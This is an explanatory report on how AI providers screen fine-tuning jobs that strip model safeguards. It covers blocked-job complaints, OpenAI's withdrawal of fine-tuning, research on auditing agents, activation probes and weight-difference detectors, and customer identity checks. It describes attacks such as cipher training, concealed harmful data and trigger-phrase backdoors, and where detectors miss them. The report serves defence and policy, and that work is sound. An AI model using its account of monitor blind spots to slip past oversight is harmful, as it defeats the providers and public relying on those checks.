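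Google applies stricter rules to the most capable models it hosts for other companies, including Anthropic's Claude Mythos and Claude Fable. It keeps logs of every prompt and response for up to 30 days, and both Google and the model's developer scan them with automated tools. Some approved projects can opt out. The same approach would suit fine-tuned models, since providers have more reason to monitor customers who have changed a model's weights.

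Filters around the model also provide some protection. Google's *Safety (Responsible AI)* describes default Gemini filters that customers cannot configure. Fine-tuning cannot remove these filters, so they can keep working even after the model has lost its trained refusals, as long as the model stays on the provider's machines.

### Which providers screen, and who keeps the weights

Google publishes much less about screening than OpenAI and Microsoft do. Its December 2025 guide to supervised fine-tuning for Gemini covers file sizes, storage regions, prices and ways to measure quality, but describes no safety scan of the data and no safety test of the resulting model. A code sample in Google's *Tuning API* shows customers how to have a tuned model graded for fluency. Google may well run safety checks without announcing them, since it also declines to explain how it detects abuse on Colab. But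 unannounced checks deter misuse less, and customers whose work is rejected have no rules to consult.

Google hosts the tuned Gemini model and, when the job ends, gives the customer the model's name and an address for sending it requests. OpenAI gives customers an identifier to use with its API. Azure customers deploy their models within Microsoft's service, and Microsoft deletes any deployment that goes unused for 15 days but keeps the underlying model. All three companies can therefore cut off access to a fine-tuned closed model after releasing it. Amazon also offers fine-tuning, of Anthropic's Claude, through its Bedrock service, as Sawers reports in *OpenAI is shutting down self-serve fine-tuning* (2026).

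Microsoft added several open-weight models to its fine-tuning service in late 2025, including Qwen3 32B and Llama 3.3 70B. In *Fine-tuning at Ignite 2025*, a post on Microsoft's blog, AliciaFrame (2025) promised customers "the same low friction experience" as with OpenAI's models. But Microsoft names only OpenAI's models in its description of the safety evaluation, so the open-weight ones may not go through the same tests.

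Blocking a fine-tuning job achieves much less when the model is open-weight than when it is closed. Someone whose job is rejected on Llama can download the original model and train it on a rented GPU, where nobody will test the result. They couldn't do this with a closed model, and could train it elsewhere only if another company also had permission to do so. Renting a GPU is also likely to be cheaper. A 3,000-example job that costs about 40 cents in computing on a much smaller open-weight model would have cost $37.50 on GPT-4o in 2024, when OpenAI charged $25 per million tokens for training.

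Specialist services such as Together AI and Thinking Machines' Tinker train open-weight models for customers who don't want to manage the hardware. For safety, the most important term of any such service is whether customers can download the trained weights. If they can, the provider may still scan the data and test the model first, but it can't monitor how the downloaded model is used.

The download can be surprisingly small. Microsoft trains with low-rank adaptation (LoRA), a common technique that leaves the original weights alone and learns a compact correction to them. A model's weights sit in large grids of numbers called matrices. For a matrix W, the fine-tuned model uses

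W′ = W + BA

where B and A are two much thinner matrices that the training adjusts. If W has 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns, it contains about 16.8 million numbers. If B has 16 columns and A has 16 rows, they contain only 131,072 numbers between them, less than 1 percent as many.

The correction, called an adapter, is useless without the original weights. A customer who received an adapter for GPT-4o from OpenAI couldn't use it without GPT-4o's weights, but anyone can download the weights of an open-weight model. Testing the adapter file alone would reveal little about how the model behaves, so the provider has to combine the adapter with the original weights and test the complete model's responses before releasing the adapter.

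### Jobs that providers block by mistake

Neither OpenAI nor Microsoft gives a false positive rate in its description of these checks. The only available evidence is a handful of complaints on the companies' support forums. It is anecdotal, because people whose jobs went through have no reason to post and outsiders cannot inspect the data. Still, the complaints give some idea of how a wrongly blocked job affects the customer and how little the customer can do about it.

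In February 2025 an Azure customer's attempt to fine-tune a model to classify text failed because of violent content, according to *RAI checks when training a fine-tuned model in Azure AI* (Ayala, 2025). The error message gave the number 70, apparently a count of the offending examples. Ayala said these examples were essential to the application, so deleting them was not a useful option.

Ayala's organisation had Microsoft's approval to change the content filters on models it deployed. That approval did not extend to training, which fits Microsoft's rule that customers cannot modify the thresholds. The rule makes sense as a defence against customers who would loosen the check and then abuse it. But under it, Microsoft can trust an organisation to run a model with weaker filters and still refuse to train a classifier for it.

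In the forum thread *Fine tuned model failing on safety evals*, an OpenAI customer reported that a version of GPT-4.1 mini had failed the safety test after training on data that had passed before. The customer had used the same settings, including the seed, a number that fixes the random choices made during training. The data seemed harmless, as it consisted of requests to analyse data, paired with plans for doing so.

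Microsoft says that repeating a fine-tuning job on its service with the same seed and settings should give the same result, except in rare cases. If that is also true of OpenAI's service, it is more likely that the test changed than that the model did. A reply in the thread supports this explanation. It said OpenAI had released an update to prevent the issue from happening again and suggested waiting a day or two before retrying.

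The customer who posted the "unsafe training file" message had checked the data in advance with OpenAI's public moderation model. Even with the threshold set at 0.001, which should flag almost anything remotely suspicious, the model flagged nothing. The customer had also fine-tuned GPT-3.5 on the same file without trouble. Evidently the fine-tuning check used a different standard from the public tool, and the customer had no way to find out what it was. Another user in the thread complained about investing time and money in a dataset "only to have the same data set blocked a month later."

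Azure waives the training charge when a job fails for safety reasons, but the customer still loses the time spent preparing the data, and perhaps a product launch. At the scale OpenAI has described, even a low error rate would affect many customers. A provider that wrongly blocked 1% of legitimate jobs would block 1,000 out of every 100,000. It could reduce the harm by telling customers which examples caused the failure and having a person review disputed cases. Both would cost money, and the first would also help anyone testing the check for weaknesses.

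### OpenAI's withdrawal

On May 7, 2026, OpenAI told developers that it was winding down self-serve fine-tuning. According to its *Deprecations* page, organisations that had never used the service lost access to training immediately. From July 2, organisations that had not run a fine-tuned model in the previous 60 days lost access too. The remaining customers can start new jobs until January 6, 2027.

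Existing fine-tuned models last only as long as the models they are based on. OpenAI scheduled the fine-tuned versions of GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and GPT-4.1 nano to shut down on October 23, 2026. In a later version of the timetable, it set January 14, 2027 as the shutdown date for GPT-4o, GPT-4o mini, GPT-4.1 and GPT-4.1 mini, and for all models customers had trained from them. Someone who fine-tunes GPT-4.1 on the last permitted day will normally have about eight days to use the result. In the forum thread *OpenAI is winding down the fine-tuning API and platform*, one customer asked whether their money and computing had been wasted.

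OpenAI said the reason was falling demand. In an email to developers that Sawers quotes, the company wrote that newer models such as GPT-5.5 were much better at following instructions and formats, and that "prompt-based approaches are now cheaper and faster". A customer who once needed to fine-tune a model on hundreds of examples to get answers in a particular format could now ask for that format in the prompt.

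The quoted passages do not mention misuse or the cost of screening. Either may have contributed, and Rinat Abdullin, an AI consultant whom Sawers also quotes, called fine-tuning expensive, risky and slow for both sellers and buyers. But nothing OpenAI has said shows that safety drove the decision. The article's wider claim that businesses are moving away from fine-tuning deserves some caution, because Sawers was writing for Tessl, which sells tools for getting better results from models without retraining them.

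Withdrawing fine-tuning protects OpenAI's own models better than any test, because users can't remove safeguards through training jobs they can't submit. OpenAI also no longer has to decide which jobs are harmful. The benefit is limited because the models involved are older ones. The newest available for supervised fine-tuning were the GPT-4.1 family from April 2025.

After OpenAI's withdrawal, customers can still fine-tune some of the same models through Microsoft's Azure. In early 2026 Microsoft told customers that from April it would be the only provider of fine-tuning for GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini, and it planned to let them run fine-tuned versions of GPT-4o until the end of March 2027. By May its service also covered GPT-4.1, o4-mini and, for selected customers, GPT-5. Azure's checks therefore matter more for OpenAI's models than they did when OpenAI also ran its own service, and Microsoft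 will increasingly be the only company screening their fine-tuning. It has said that it wants to stop "bad actors from intentionally trying to adapt powerful models for malicious outcomes".

The loss of OpenAI's checks probably matters less for safeguard removal as a whole. Anyone who wanted an unrestricted model already had good reasons to choose open weights, which cost less to train and come with no test. The larger effect may be on honest customers who still need fine-tuning. Some will move to Microsoft, Google or Amazon. Others will train open-weight models on rented machines. Laurie Voss of the software company Arize, also quoted by Sawers, describes a small group of companies that are doing more training than ever on their own GPU clusters. If customers who train models themselves accidentally weaken a model's refusals, there may be no provider to test the model and tell them.

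## How often harmful fine-tuning jobs are caught

Egler, Schulman and Carlini (2025) ran the most detailed public test of how many harmful fine-tuning jobs a provider could catch, reported in *Detecting Adversarial Fine-tuning with Auditing Agents*. They built an auditing agent, an AI system that inspects a job's training data and the resulting model and gives the job a risk score. At best, it flagged 56.2 percent of harmful jobs while wrongly flagging 1 percent of harmless ones. Schulman works at Thinking Machines, which runs Tinker, and Carlini works at Anthropic, so both employers have a use for such a tool.

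### How the agent audits a job

The agent is Claude Sonnet 4, an Anthropic model from 2025, with written instructions and no special training. It gets the customer's training data, the original model and the fine-tuned one. It can read training examples one at a time, request a summary of the whole dataset, put the same question to both models and compare the answers, and write and run code. It can also run a standard test of 330 harmful requests, unchanged or adapted to something it noticed in the data. The agent chooses which tools to use and in what order, and stops when it has enough evidence.

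The summary matters because an agent that samples a few lines from a long file could easily miss the examples that undo a model's refusals. Qi and colleagues found in 2023 that ten such examples can be enough.

Adapting the test matters because some fine-tuned models comply with harmful requests only under particular conditions. In one audit, a fine-tuned model gave harmful answers to 10 percent of requests under a normal instruction and to 84 percent under conditions matching its training data. A provider that tested only with the normal instruction might have released the model.

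At the end of the audit, the agent scores the job from 0 to 10, where 0 to 2 means minimal risk and 9 or 10 means severe, systematic failures. The provider picks a threshold and treats every job that reaches it as harmful. A higher threshold produces fewer false alarms but misses more harmful jobs.

### Eight harmful models and five harmless ones

Egler and colleagues made 13 fine-tuned models through OpenAI's API, from GPT-3.5, GPT-4o and GPT-4.1. The eight harmful ones were replications of published attacks:

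- two models that drop their refusals under a particular instruction
- two trained on data with concealed harmful content
- one trained on a file in which 1 percent of the examples were harmful
- one trained to write insecure code, which can make a model behave badly in other areas too
- one trained on insecure code that misbehaves only when a trigger phrase appears (a backdoor)
- one trained on another misbehaving model's output, with nothing visibly harmful in it.

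The five harmless models had learned to follow general instructions, give helpful answers, link proteins to diseases, write in Kashmiri, and produce insecure code for teaching. The last two are hard cases that a real provider would also face.

All eight harmful jobs had passed OpenAI's checks, so the 56.2 percent is a share of the jobs that existing screening lets through. Cruder jobs would probably be easier to catch. OpenAI's public moderation model flagged nothing in most of the harmful files. In the file that was 99 percent harmless, it flagged some of the harmless examples and none of the harmful ones.

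### What the agent caught and missed

Egler and colleagues ran more than 1,400 audits. For each set of tools, the agent audited every model 20 times, which gave 160 audits of harmful jobs and 100 of harmless ones. The table shows the percentage of audits of harmful jobs that the agent flagged at three false positive rates.

| Tools available to the agent | 0% false positives | 1% | 5% |
|---|---|---|---|
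| Questions to both models | 0 | 1.4 | 6.9 |
| Standard test | 0.6 | 19.4 | 29.4 |
| Training data | 18.1 | 23.1 | 43.1 |
| Data and questions | 5.6 | 20.3 | 40.4 |
| Data, questions, adapted test | 45.3 | 47.7 | 57.6 |
| Data, questions, adapted test, summary | 0 | 4.2 | 59.5 |
| Data, questions, adapted test, summary, code | 6.2 | 56.2 | 60.1 |

Questions alone were almost useless, because the agent needed the data to choose what to ask. The standard test, which is the closest thing here to the fixed safety tests that OpenAI and Microsoft describe, caught about a fifth of these jobs on its own.

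More tools did not always help. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar problem with 56 models that had hidden behaviours. A tool would turn up the relevant evidence, but the agent would fail to use it.

In the last two rows, letting the agent run code raised detection from 4.2 to 56.2 percent at a 1 percent false positive rate, but only from 59.5 to 60.1 percent at a 5 percent rate. The small number of harmless audits is a likelier reason for this difference than the code itself. There were only 100, so the 1 percent rate allows just one false alarm. Six of the eight sample reports that Egler and colleagues published on harmful jobs give a score of 9. If two harmless audits also score 9, the threshold has to rise to 10, and most of the harmful jobs then fall below it.

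So the 56.2 percent figure is uncertain. One false alarm in 100 independent audits would be consistent with a true false-alarm rate from nearly zero to about 5.4 percent (the 95 percent confidence interval), and these audits were not independent, because they tested the same five models repeatedly. The 56.2 percent is also the best result from several sets of tools, chosen after the results were known. A provider with thousands of different customers should expect to do somewhat worse.

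With all the tools, the agent caught every kind of harmful job at least some of the time. It did worst on the model trained on another model's output, where the data contained almost no evidence of harm. It had much more trouble decoding one of the two jobs with concealed content than the other. It usually missed the file with 1 percent harmful examples until it could get a summary of the whole file.

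Scoring caused some of the misses. The sample report on the insecure-code model describes severe security vulnerabilities but gives the model an 8, which passes when the threshold is 9.

Some of the false alarms were understandable. The agent gave the protein model high scores because it mistook the training data for false medical information. The Kashmiri model sometimes failed to refuse harmful requests in Kashmiri, though its answers were mostly gibberish. Even the model trained on general instructions gave harmful answers to 7.3 percent of the standard requests, up from 5.3 percent before training. Egler and colleagues counted all three models as harmless.

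### What an audit costs

An audit that used only the training data and questions to both models cost about $1 and took several minutes, while the average fine-tuning job in the study cost $120. Such audits caught 20.3 percent of harmful jobs at a 1 percent false positive rate. The tools behind the 56.2 percent figure make an audit longer and more expensive.

Egler and colleagues also tried repeating the cheap audit. Ten agents audited each job separately, and an eleventh read their reports and investigated further before giving the final score. This raised the share of harmful jobs caught from 20.3 to 50.7 percent at a 1 percent false alarm rate, and from 5.6 to 49.4 percent with no false alarms. The combined audit would cost at least ten times as much as a single one, but would add only about a tenth to the cost of an average job.

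The detection rate also depends on which model runs the agent. With the same two tools, OpenAI's o3 caught 16.6 percent, slightly less than Claude Sonnet 4. Much stronger models released since then may well catch more, but attackers could also use them to design harmful jobs. Egler and colleagues tried to mislead the agent and failed, but they think a sophisticated attacker might succeed.

### Ten thousand jobs

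A 1 percent false positive rate sounds low, but what it means for a provider depends on how many jobs are harmful in the first place. Suppose a service receives 10,000 jobs and 50 of them are harmful. That number is an assumption, chosen to show the arithmetic. At the agent's best rates:

harmful jobs caught = 0.562 × 50 ≈ 28

harmless jobs flagged = 0.01 × 9,950 ≈ 100

share of alerts that are right = 28 ÷ (28 + 100) ≈ 22 percent

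So nearly four out of five alerts would flag a customer who had done nothing wrong. The next table shows the same calculation for other assumed numbers of harmful jobs.

| Harmful jobs per 10,000 (assumed) | Caught | Missed | Harmless jobs flagged | Alerts that are right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 6 | 4 | 100 | 5% |
| 50 | 28 | 22 | 100 | 22% |
| 100 | 56 | 44 | 99 | 36% |

The number of false alarms is nearly the same in every row because almost all the jobs are harmless, but the number of correct alerts varies. If the actual false positive rate were 5 percent, which the data don't rule out, the provider with 50 harmful jobs would flag about 500 harmless ones, and only around 5 percent of its alerts would be correct.

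A provider could not fill in the first column from its count of blocked jobs alone, because that count would include false alarms and leave out every harmful job that the checks missed. To estimate the real number, the provider would need people to closely examine a random sample of all jobs, including ones that passed.

At these rates, closing accounts automatically would be hard to justify. A more reasonable response to an alert is to withhold the model while a person reviews the case. With 50 harmful jobs, there would be 128 cases to review. If each took two hours (another assumption), the reviews would take one person more than six 40-hour weeks. A large company could manage that, and the cost would be small compared with the $1.2 million that 10,000 jobs would bring in at the study's average price.

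Finding people who can judge the cases may be harder than paying for their time. Judging the study's false alarms would have required a biologist, a Kashmiri speaker and someone who teaches secure programming. Reviewers would also need to read the customer's data, prompt both models and ask what the model is for. Microsoft keeps only the result of its safety test, so it would need a different arrangement with its customers.

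Repeating the audit might reduce the number of false alarms that reach a person. A second audit would clear 99 of the 100 harmless jobs if errors were random, but they probably aren't, since some harmless models, such as the protein one, scored high on average over many audits. Still, a customer who retrains a model every month on similar data would need a full review only once and could be cleared quickly after that.

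Reviewers can weed out false alarms among the alerts they receive, but they can't catch the 22 harmful jobs that the agent missed, because it raised no alerts for them.

### Monitoring a model's internal activity

*Towards Safeguarding LLM Fine-tuning APIs against Cipher Attacks* (Youstra, Mahfoud et al., 2025) reports a much higher detection figure, above 99 percent, for one particular threat. In this attack, the customer teaches the model an encoding, and the model then answers harmful requests written in it while refusing the same requests in plain language. The paper introduces CIFR, a benchmark for training data with concealed content.

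CIFR contains harmful jobs that use seven encodings, and harmless jobs such as general question answering, protein research and copying the skills of a stronger model. Youstra and colleagues fine-tuned Llama 3.1 70B separately on each dataset. They left three of the encodings out of the monitor's training to test whether it could handle encodings it had not seen.

Their monitor is a probe, a simple formula that reads a model's activations. These are the long lists of numbers that each layer of the model passes on to the next as it processes text. The probe looks at the activations from one layer at the last token of a request. In its usual form it computes

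p = σ(w · h + b)

where h is the list of activations, w is a list of weights learned from labelled examples, b is a constant, and σ squeezes the result into a number between 0 and 1. If p is above a threshold, the provider rejects the request or sends it for review.

Probes can work on text that looks innocent because the model has to recover the hidden meaning before it can answer. *Segment-Level Coherence for Robust Harmful Intent Probing in LLMs* (2026) supports that explanation. Before a model had learned an encoding, probes did little better than guessing. After fine-tuning taught the model the encoding, the same probes reached an AUROC of 98.85 percent without being retrained. AUROC is the chance that a randomly chosen harmful case scores higher than a randomly chosen harmless one, so guessing gives 50 percent.

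In CIFR, the probe detected between 96.8 and 100 percent of the harmful requests, depending on the encoding, with an average of 99.4 percent. OpenAI's moderation model detected none in six of the encodings and 0.2 percent in the seventh. A separate Claude model that read the requests and was told to look for encoded messages detected between 45.8 and 100 percent.

The probe's 99 percent and the agent's 56 percent measure different things, because the agent judges a whole fine-tuning job once, before release, while the probe judges single requests to a model already in use. If the probe wrongly flagged 0.4 percent of harmless requests, an application that handles 10,000 of them a day would set off 40 false alarms daily. The probe also needs the model's activations, so the provider can't run it on a copy that a customer has downloaded.

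The figure also does not apply to other threats. When Youstra and colleagues trained the probe on plain text alone, it did poorly on encodings, but it improved sharply once they added even one family of encodings to the training data. A provider would therefore need examples of each kind of attack it hopes to catch. *Monitoring Activations for Real-Time Detection of Cyber Misuse* (2026) similarly says that extending probes from hacking to biological weapons would take new training data, policies and evaluations for each kind of harm. CIFR also leaves out attackers who know about the probe and try to evade it.

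Another weakness of the benchmark is that CIFR includes only harmful requests for the models that had learned an encoding, so a monitor that flagged every encoded message would have scored 100 percent. The probe may have learned to recognise harm, as Youstra and colleagues believe, but we can't tell from these scores.

*Prompt-Injection Probes Learn the Conversation, Not Just the Injection* (2026) tested probes for prompt injection, in which someone plants instructions in material that a model will read. Standard probes scored almost perfectly in the usual evaluation but wrongly flagged a median of 80 percent of harmless conversations that closely matched the malicious ones. Training on matched harmless examples cut the median to 17 percent. CIFR would be a stronger test if it included matched harmless examples too.

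*Fundamental Limitations in Pointwise Defences of LLM Finetuning APIs* (Davies, Winsor and colleagues, 2025), which AISI staff co-authored, showed that checks on individual training examples or requests have a basic limit, however well each check performs on the cases it was built for.

### Reading the change in the weights

Several studies from 2026 assess the whole job by comparing the model's weights before and after training. *Harmful SFT Leaves a Continuous Trace in LLM Checkpoint Updates* (Bao, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reports the most impressive results. Its method, TRACE, works without reading the customer's data or prompting the model, which would suit a provider that has promised not to look at customers' files.

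The provider first trains some reference models of its own, some on purely harmful examples and others on harmless ones. It averages the weight changes in each group to get a typical harmful change, μ_C, and a typical harmless one, μ_N. When a customer's job arrives, TRACE finds the mixture of the two that best matches the change ΔW in the customer's model:

ΔW ≈ γ_C μ_C + γ_N μ_N

The risk score is then γ_C ÷ (γ_C + γ_N), which is close to 0 if the change looks entirely harmless and close to 1 if it looks entirely harmful. Four to eight reference models of each kind worked nearly as well as 16.

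Across four models with 7 to 8 billion weights, TRACE had an AUROC between 0.91 and 1.00, depending on the test. In one test, Bao and colleagues trained pairs of models on identical harmful requests, one to comply and the other to refuse. Because both training files are full of harmful requests, a data scan might reject both, but TRACE distinguished the models with an AUROC of 0.988. It still scored 0.995 when only 5 percent of the training examples were harmful.

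TRACE failed on backdoors, with an AUROC of 0.23. This is worse than guessing and means that TRACE usually rated the backdoored model as less harmful than the clean one. Adding backdoored models to the references raised the AUROC to 0.72. Like the probe, TRACE works best on kinds of harm it already has examples of.

A provider also can't use an AUROC directly in the calculation for 10,000 jobs, because an AUROC averages over every possible threshold and the provider can only use the ones with few false alarms. For example, the auditing agent caught 56.2 percent with one set of tools and 47.7 percent with a smaller set, but the smaller set had the higher AUROC (0.865 versus 0.811).

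Bao and colleagues retested some rival methods on the same models and got weak results. *CANARY* (Parekh, 2026) proposed a way to detect contaminated training from activations without labelled examples. In the retest, its AUROC was 0.66 to 0.73. *Watch the Weights* (Zhong and Raghunathan, 2026) reported high precision for a check on weight changes, but an adapted version scored 0.57 to 0.66. Bao and colleagues had reason to want TRACE to do better, and their adaptation may have weakened the other methods. A provider should still want the same kind of outside retest of TRACE before relying on it.

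*Can an LLM Find a Backdoor by Reading a Model's Weights?* (Bulut, 2026) measured false alarms on far more clean models than the auditing-agent study did. A script summarised each weight change on one page, and a language model compared the page with a short description of what the training was meant to do. The language model flagged 40 of 47 backdoored models (85 percent) and 7 of 320 clean ones (2.2 percent). The base model had only 270 million weights, and the main backdoor made it write code that contacted the wrong web address, so the test differs considerably from detecting safeguard removal.

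As an illustration, if 50 of 10,000 jobs were harmful, a detector with these rates would catch 43 of them and flag about 218 harmless ones, so only 16 percent of its alerts would be right. That share is lower than the auditing agent's, even though the detection rate is much higher. When harmful jobs are rare, halving the false positive rate helps a provider's reviewers more than catching a few more harmful jobs.

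Bulut's method also detected none of 48 backdoored adapters, the format Microsoft's service uses. The same language model detected 41 of them when given a comparison of what the original and fine-tuned models were likely to write. TRACE did work on adapters, so reading weights can work on this format, but running the model was clearly better for finding this backdoor.

In *Introspection Adapters*, Shenoy, Yang and colleagues (2026) tried to get a fine-tuned model to describe what it had learned. They trained an add-on to do this, using hundreds of models with known behaviours, then attached it to nine models trained on concealed harmful content. The add-on identified the behaviour in 57.8 percent of attempts, and at least once in seven of the nine models.

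That figure looks similar to the auditing agent's 56.2 percent but isn't directly comparable, because Shenoy and colleagues allowed five guesses per attempt and counted a success if any was right. They also found that the add-on has a high false positive rate, as it tends to report bad behaviour in models that have none. It could help a reviewer decide what to test in a suspicious model, but a provider that blocked jobs based on its output would turn away a lot of honest customers.

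## What identity checks on customers add

A fine-tuning provider can judge an alert better if it knows whose job triggered it. A file of hacking exercises looks ordinary coming from a security firm that has been a customer for two years, but much less so coming from an account opened that morning. Know-your-customer (KYC) checks, in which a company verifies who its customers are and sometimes what they intend, can supply that information. Most proposals for using them in computing borrow from banking.

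### How banks check their customers

American banks must identify their customers and verify the details, assess how risky each customer is, examine the riskier ones more closely, monitor accounts and report suspicious activity to the government. If a customer is a company, the bank must also identify its beneficial owners, the people who ultimately own or control it. Egan and Heim (2023), in *Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers*, use these duties as a model for companies that rent out computing. The table shows how each step might work at a GPU cloud or a fine-tuning API.

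| Step | Bank | GPU cloud or fine-tuning API |
|---|---|---|
| Identify | Record the customer's name, address and date of birth, and any beneficial owners | Record the name, contact details, means of payment and the internet addresses used to log in |
| Verify | Check a passport or an official register | Check the same documents, or settle for a working phone number or payment card |
| Assess risk | Ask more of a company with unclear owners or funding | Ask more of a new customer who wants many GPUs or has a sensitive purpose |
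| Monitor | Compare payments with the customer's stated business | Compare the size and kind of job with the stated purpose |
| Report | Send reports of suspicious activity to the Treasury | Warn the customer, close the account or go to the police |

The comparison with banking is weakest on reporting. Banks report to the Financial Crimes Enforcement Network (FinCEN), a Treasury agency for which the 2024 federal budget set aside $229 million. Egan and Heim point out that cloud computing has no established equivalent.

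From 1972 to 1985 regulators did not enforce the reporting requirements, and few banks complied. Reports rose sharply only after the Bank of Boston received a $500,000 penalty in 1985, and customers became more evasive at the same time. By 2022 US financial institutions were spending an estimated $40.7 billion a year on complying with financial crime rules.

Those rules are still changing. Debevoise's *Treasury's 2026 Regulatory Plan* (2026) describes proposals to change what banks' anti-money-laundering programmes must contain. ABA Banking Journal (2026) reports that FinCEN expects to propose a new version of its customer due diligence rule next spring.

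### What a name can and cannot tell a provider

Identity checks mainly help deter and trace people. *Global Shell Games*, by Findley, Nielson and Sharman, describes an arms deal between North Korea and Iran that went through a shell company, which has no real business of its own. New Zealand law required the company to name only a single stand-in director, so investigators never learned who was behind the deal. Customers who have handed over a passport know that the police could trace them, which may deter them. No published figures show how many people identity checks would deter from removing a model's safeguards.

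Even a verified name helps an investigator only after other evidence has connected a stripped model with an account.

KYC also doesn't help a provider recognise a harmful job. A student training a model to answer questions in Welsh and somebody removing its refusals could both have valid passports, and the same customer could run both jobs.

KYC can still help a provider decide how to respond to an alert. Suppose 1 in 1,000 jobs from established customers is harmful, compared with 1 in 20 from customers the provider knows nothing about. At the auditing agent's best rates, about 5 percent of the alerts about established customers would be correct, and about 75 percent of those about unknown customers. A reviewer would therefore want to know who the customer is. The proportions of harmful jobs are made up, and the example assumes that the provider can tell risky customers from safe ones.

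### A scheme for the largest customers

Egan, of the Harvard Kennedy School, and Heim, of the Centre for the Governance of AI, wanted the US government to know who was training the most powerful models. Their scheme would apply to customers who use at least as much computing as it took to train GPT-4. Providers would record each customer's directors and beneficial owners, check them against government lists, ask in general terms what the computing was for, and report high-risk customers.

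The threshold is practical because cloud companies already count chip hours for billing, so they can tell when a customer is approaching the limit without reading any code or data. Egan and Heim suggest warnings at 50 and 80 percent of the threshold. They expect few borderline cases, because most customers use either far less computing than the threshold or far more.

Removing safeguards costs far less than training a large model. Egan and Heim cite an estimate that GPT-4 cost $50 million to train. That is more than 11,000 times the $4,400 that Anthropic spent removing safeguards from GLM-5.3, and 125 million times the cost of a 40-cent job on a small model.

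They accept this gap. They write that some smaller models also raise concerns about weapons or hacking, but that a threshold low enough to include every model would produce too much information to be useful and would burden the whole industry. They would leave those risks to other safeguards. They also admit that a provider would struggle to verify what a customer says about a job's purpose, especially on machines with confidential computing.

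A 2021 executive order had already told the Commerce Department to propose identity checks for cloud customers. Egan and Heim suggested the government could combine these with their own scheme, with light checks for everyone and thorough ones above the threshold. Somebody fine-tuning a small model would face only the light checks.

### The American cloud rule and what followed it

The US Department of Commerce's *Taking Additional Steps To Address the National Emergency* (January 2024) proposed light checks of this kind. American cloud providers, and foreign companies reselling their services, would have to verify the identity of every foreign customer, however little computing the customer used. The proposal explicitly included free and trial offers.

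The draft covered services on which customers can run software they choose. Free notebook services probably fit that description. A fine-tuning API probably doesn't, because its customers upload data and the provider runs the training program.

Providers would collect each customer's name, address, email address, phone number, source of payment and IP addresses. They could choose how to verify these details, as long as they formed a reasonable belief about who the customer was. They would keep the records for two years after the customer last used or closed the account, which would help an investigator who found a model months after someone had removed its safeguards.

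The draft left a large gap because it would require providers to verify only foreign customers. Americans would supply the same details, but nobody would have to check them. The Department of Commerce itself asked for comments on whether providers could use these details to tell foreign customers from American ones.

A separate part of the draft would have made providers report foreign customers who trained large AI models that could help with cyberattacks. The Department of Commerce had yet to set the technical conditions, but said they might include the amount of computing used to pre-train the model. It defined training as any process by which a model learns from data, so fine-tuning a very large model might have counted. Fine-tuning a model with 8 billion weights almost certainly would not have, and neither would abliteration, because the model learns nothing from data in that process.

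The rule has not taken effect. AGORA's *AI Cloud KYC Proposed Rule (Department of Commerce)*, an entry in a database of AI policy, listed it in March 2025 as proposed but not enacted, and no final version appears to have followed. President Trump revoked the executive order behind the AI-training reports in January 2025, but the order behind the identity checks still stands. The White House's *Continuation of the National Emergency With Respect to Significant Malicious Cyber-Enabled Activities* (2026) cites it among the measures in force, so the Commerce Department could still finish the identity-check half of the rule.

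The newer American rules are meant to keep advanced chips from Chinese companies. A January chip-export rule (Federal Register, 2026) makes "rigorous" know-your-customer (KYC) checks a condition of certain exports, so that recipients do not let unauthorised parties use the chips remotely.

In November the Bureau of Industry and Security, the Commerce Department's export-control agency, announced a broader measure in *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026). The measure is meant to stop companies from getting round chip restrictions by renting the chips in a third country. According to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), an exporter now needs a licence if it knows its chips will go into a data centre that provides "significant" computing to companies based in China, other arms-embargoed countries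 or Macau.

"Significant" means more than 12 million units of total processing performance, a measure that combines a chip's speed with the precision of its arithmetic. An Nvidia H100, a common data-centre chip, rates about 15,800 units, so the threshold is about 760 H100s. Sixty-four H100s, enough to repeat Anthropic's work on GLM-5.3 in a day and a half, total about 1 million units. The rule gives data centres a reason to learn where their corporate customers are based, but it doesn't require them to identify a person who rents one GPU for an afternoon.

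### Checks that AI companies already use

AI companies have introduced identity checks without waiting for a law. OpenAI lets organisations get access to its most advanced models by verifying their identity. According to Techzine's *OpenAI set to require ID verification for access to future AI models*, somebody at the organisation must show a government ID from a supported country, and each ID can verify only one organisation every 90 days. Not every organisation is eligible.

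Each ID can verify only one organisation every 90 days, or about four a year, which makes it harder for a banned customer to return. By comparison, the cryptocurrency miners who abused GitHub could open several accounts a minute.

OpenAI said it introduced verification because a small minority of developers were deliberately breaking its usage policies. Dataconomy suggests that OpenAI may also have wanted to prevent the theft of its technology, after an investigation involving a group linked to the Chinese company DeepSeek. Even after verification, OpenAI tells customers, some models and programmes need a separate review.

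Many people use OpenAI's models through another company's app, which makes them harder to identify because OpenAI's customer is the app's developer. OpenAI asks developers to attach a safety identifier to each request, a code that stays the same whenever a given user returns. It recommends deriving the code from the user's email address or user name in a way that conceals the original. OpenAI can then recognise a returning user without learning who they are.

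With identifiers, OpenAI can act against one person instead of a whole company. It may hold back an answer while it runs more checks, and if it is highly confident the user has broken its policies, it blocks that identifier from its models. It currently does this for suspicious biology and chemistry requests. Without identifiers, a developer whose app keeps producing high-risk requests gets a warning and, usually after seven days, loses access to the model for all its users.

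OpenAI recommends identifiers but does not require them, and relies on developers to stop blocked users from opening new accounts. An investigator would need the developer's records to match an identifier to a name. OpenAI says it cannot currently unblock an identifier, so a mistaken block can be permanent. Still, a company that resells fine-tuning could send the provider a similar identifier with every job, and the provider would then notice if the same person kept submitting suspicious files.

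Identity checks can also give people more access. OpenAI has a programme for life scientists who need a less restricted version of its services, and vetted security organisations can get closed models without the usual cyber safeguards. A researcher who qualifies has less reason to download a model with its safeguards removed. This may be the most useful way identity checks help police safeguard removal, because it reduces legitimate demand, and a provider that knows its vetted users can treat the remaining jobs with more suspicion.

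Free services ask for much less. Kaggle, for example, asks for a phone number, and GitLab asks for a payment card. Companies that commented on the American cloud rule said providers normally require an email address and a means of payment. A card is useful evidence of identity because the bank that issued it has usually checked who the customer is. The host sees only the card details, but the police can ask the bank for its identity records.

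### What happened when researchers posed as customers

Laws requiring identity checks do not guarantee that companies carry them out. The best evidence comes from audits of firms that set up shell companies. International standards require these firms to identify their customers.

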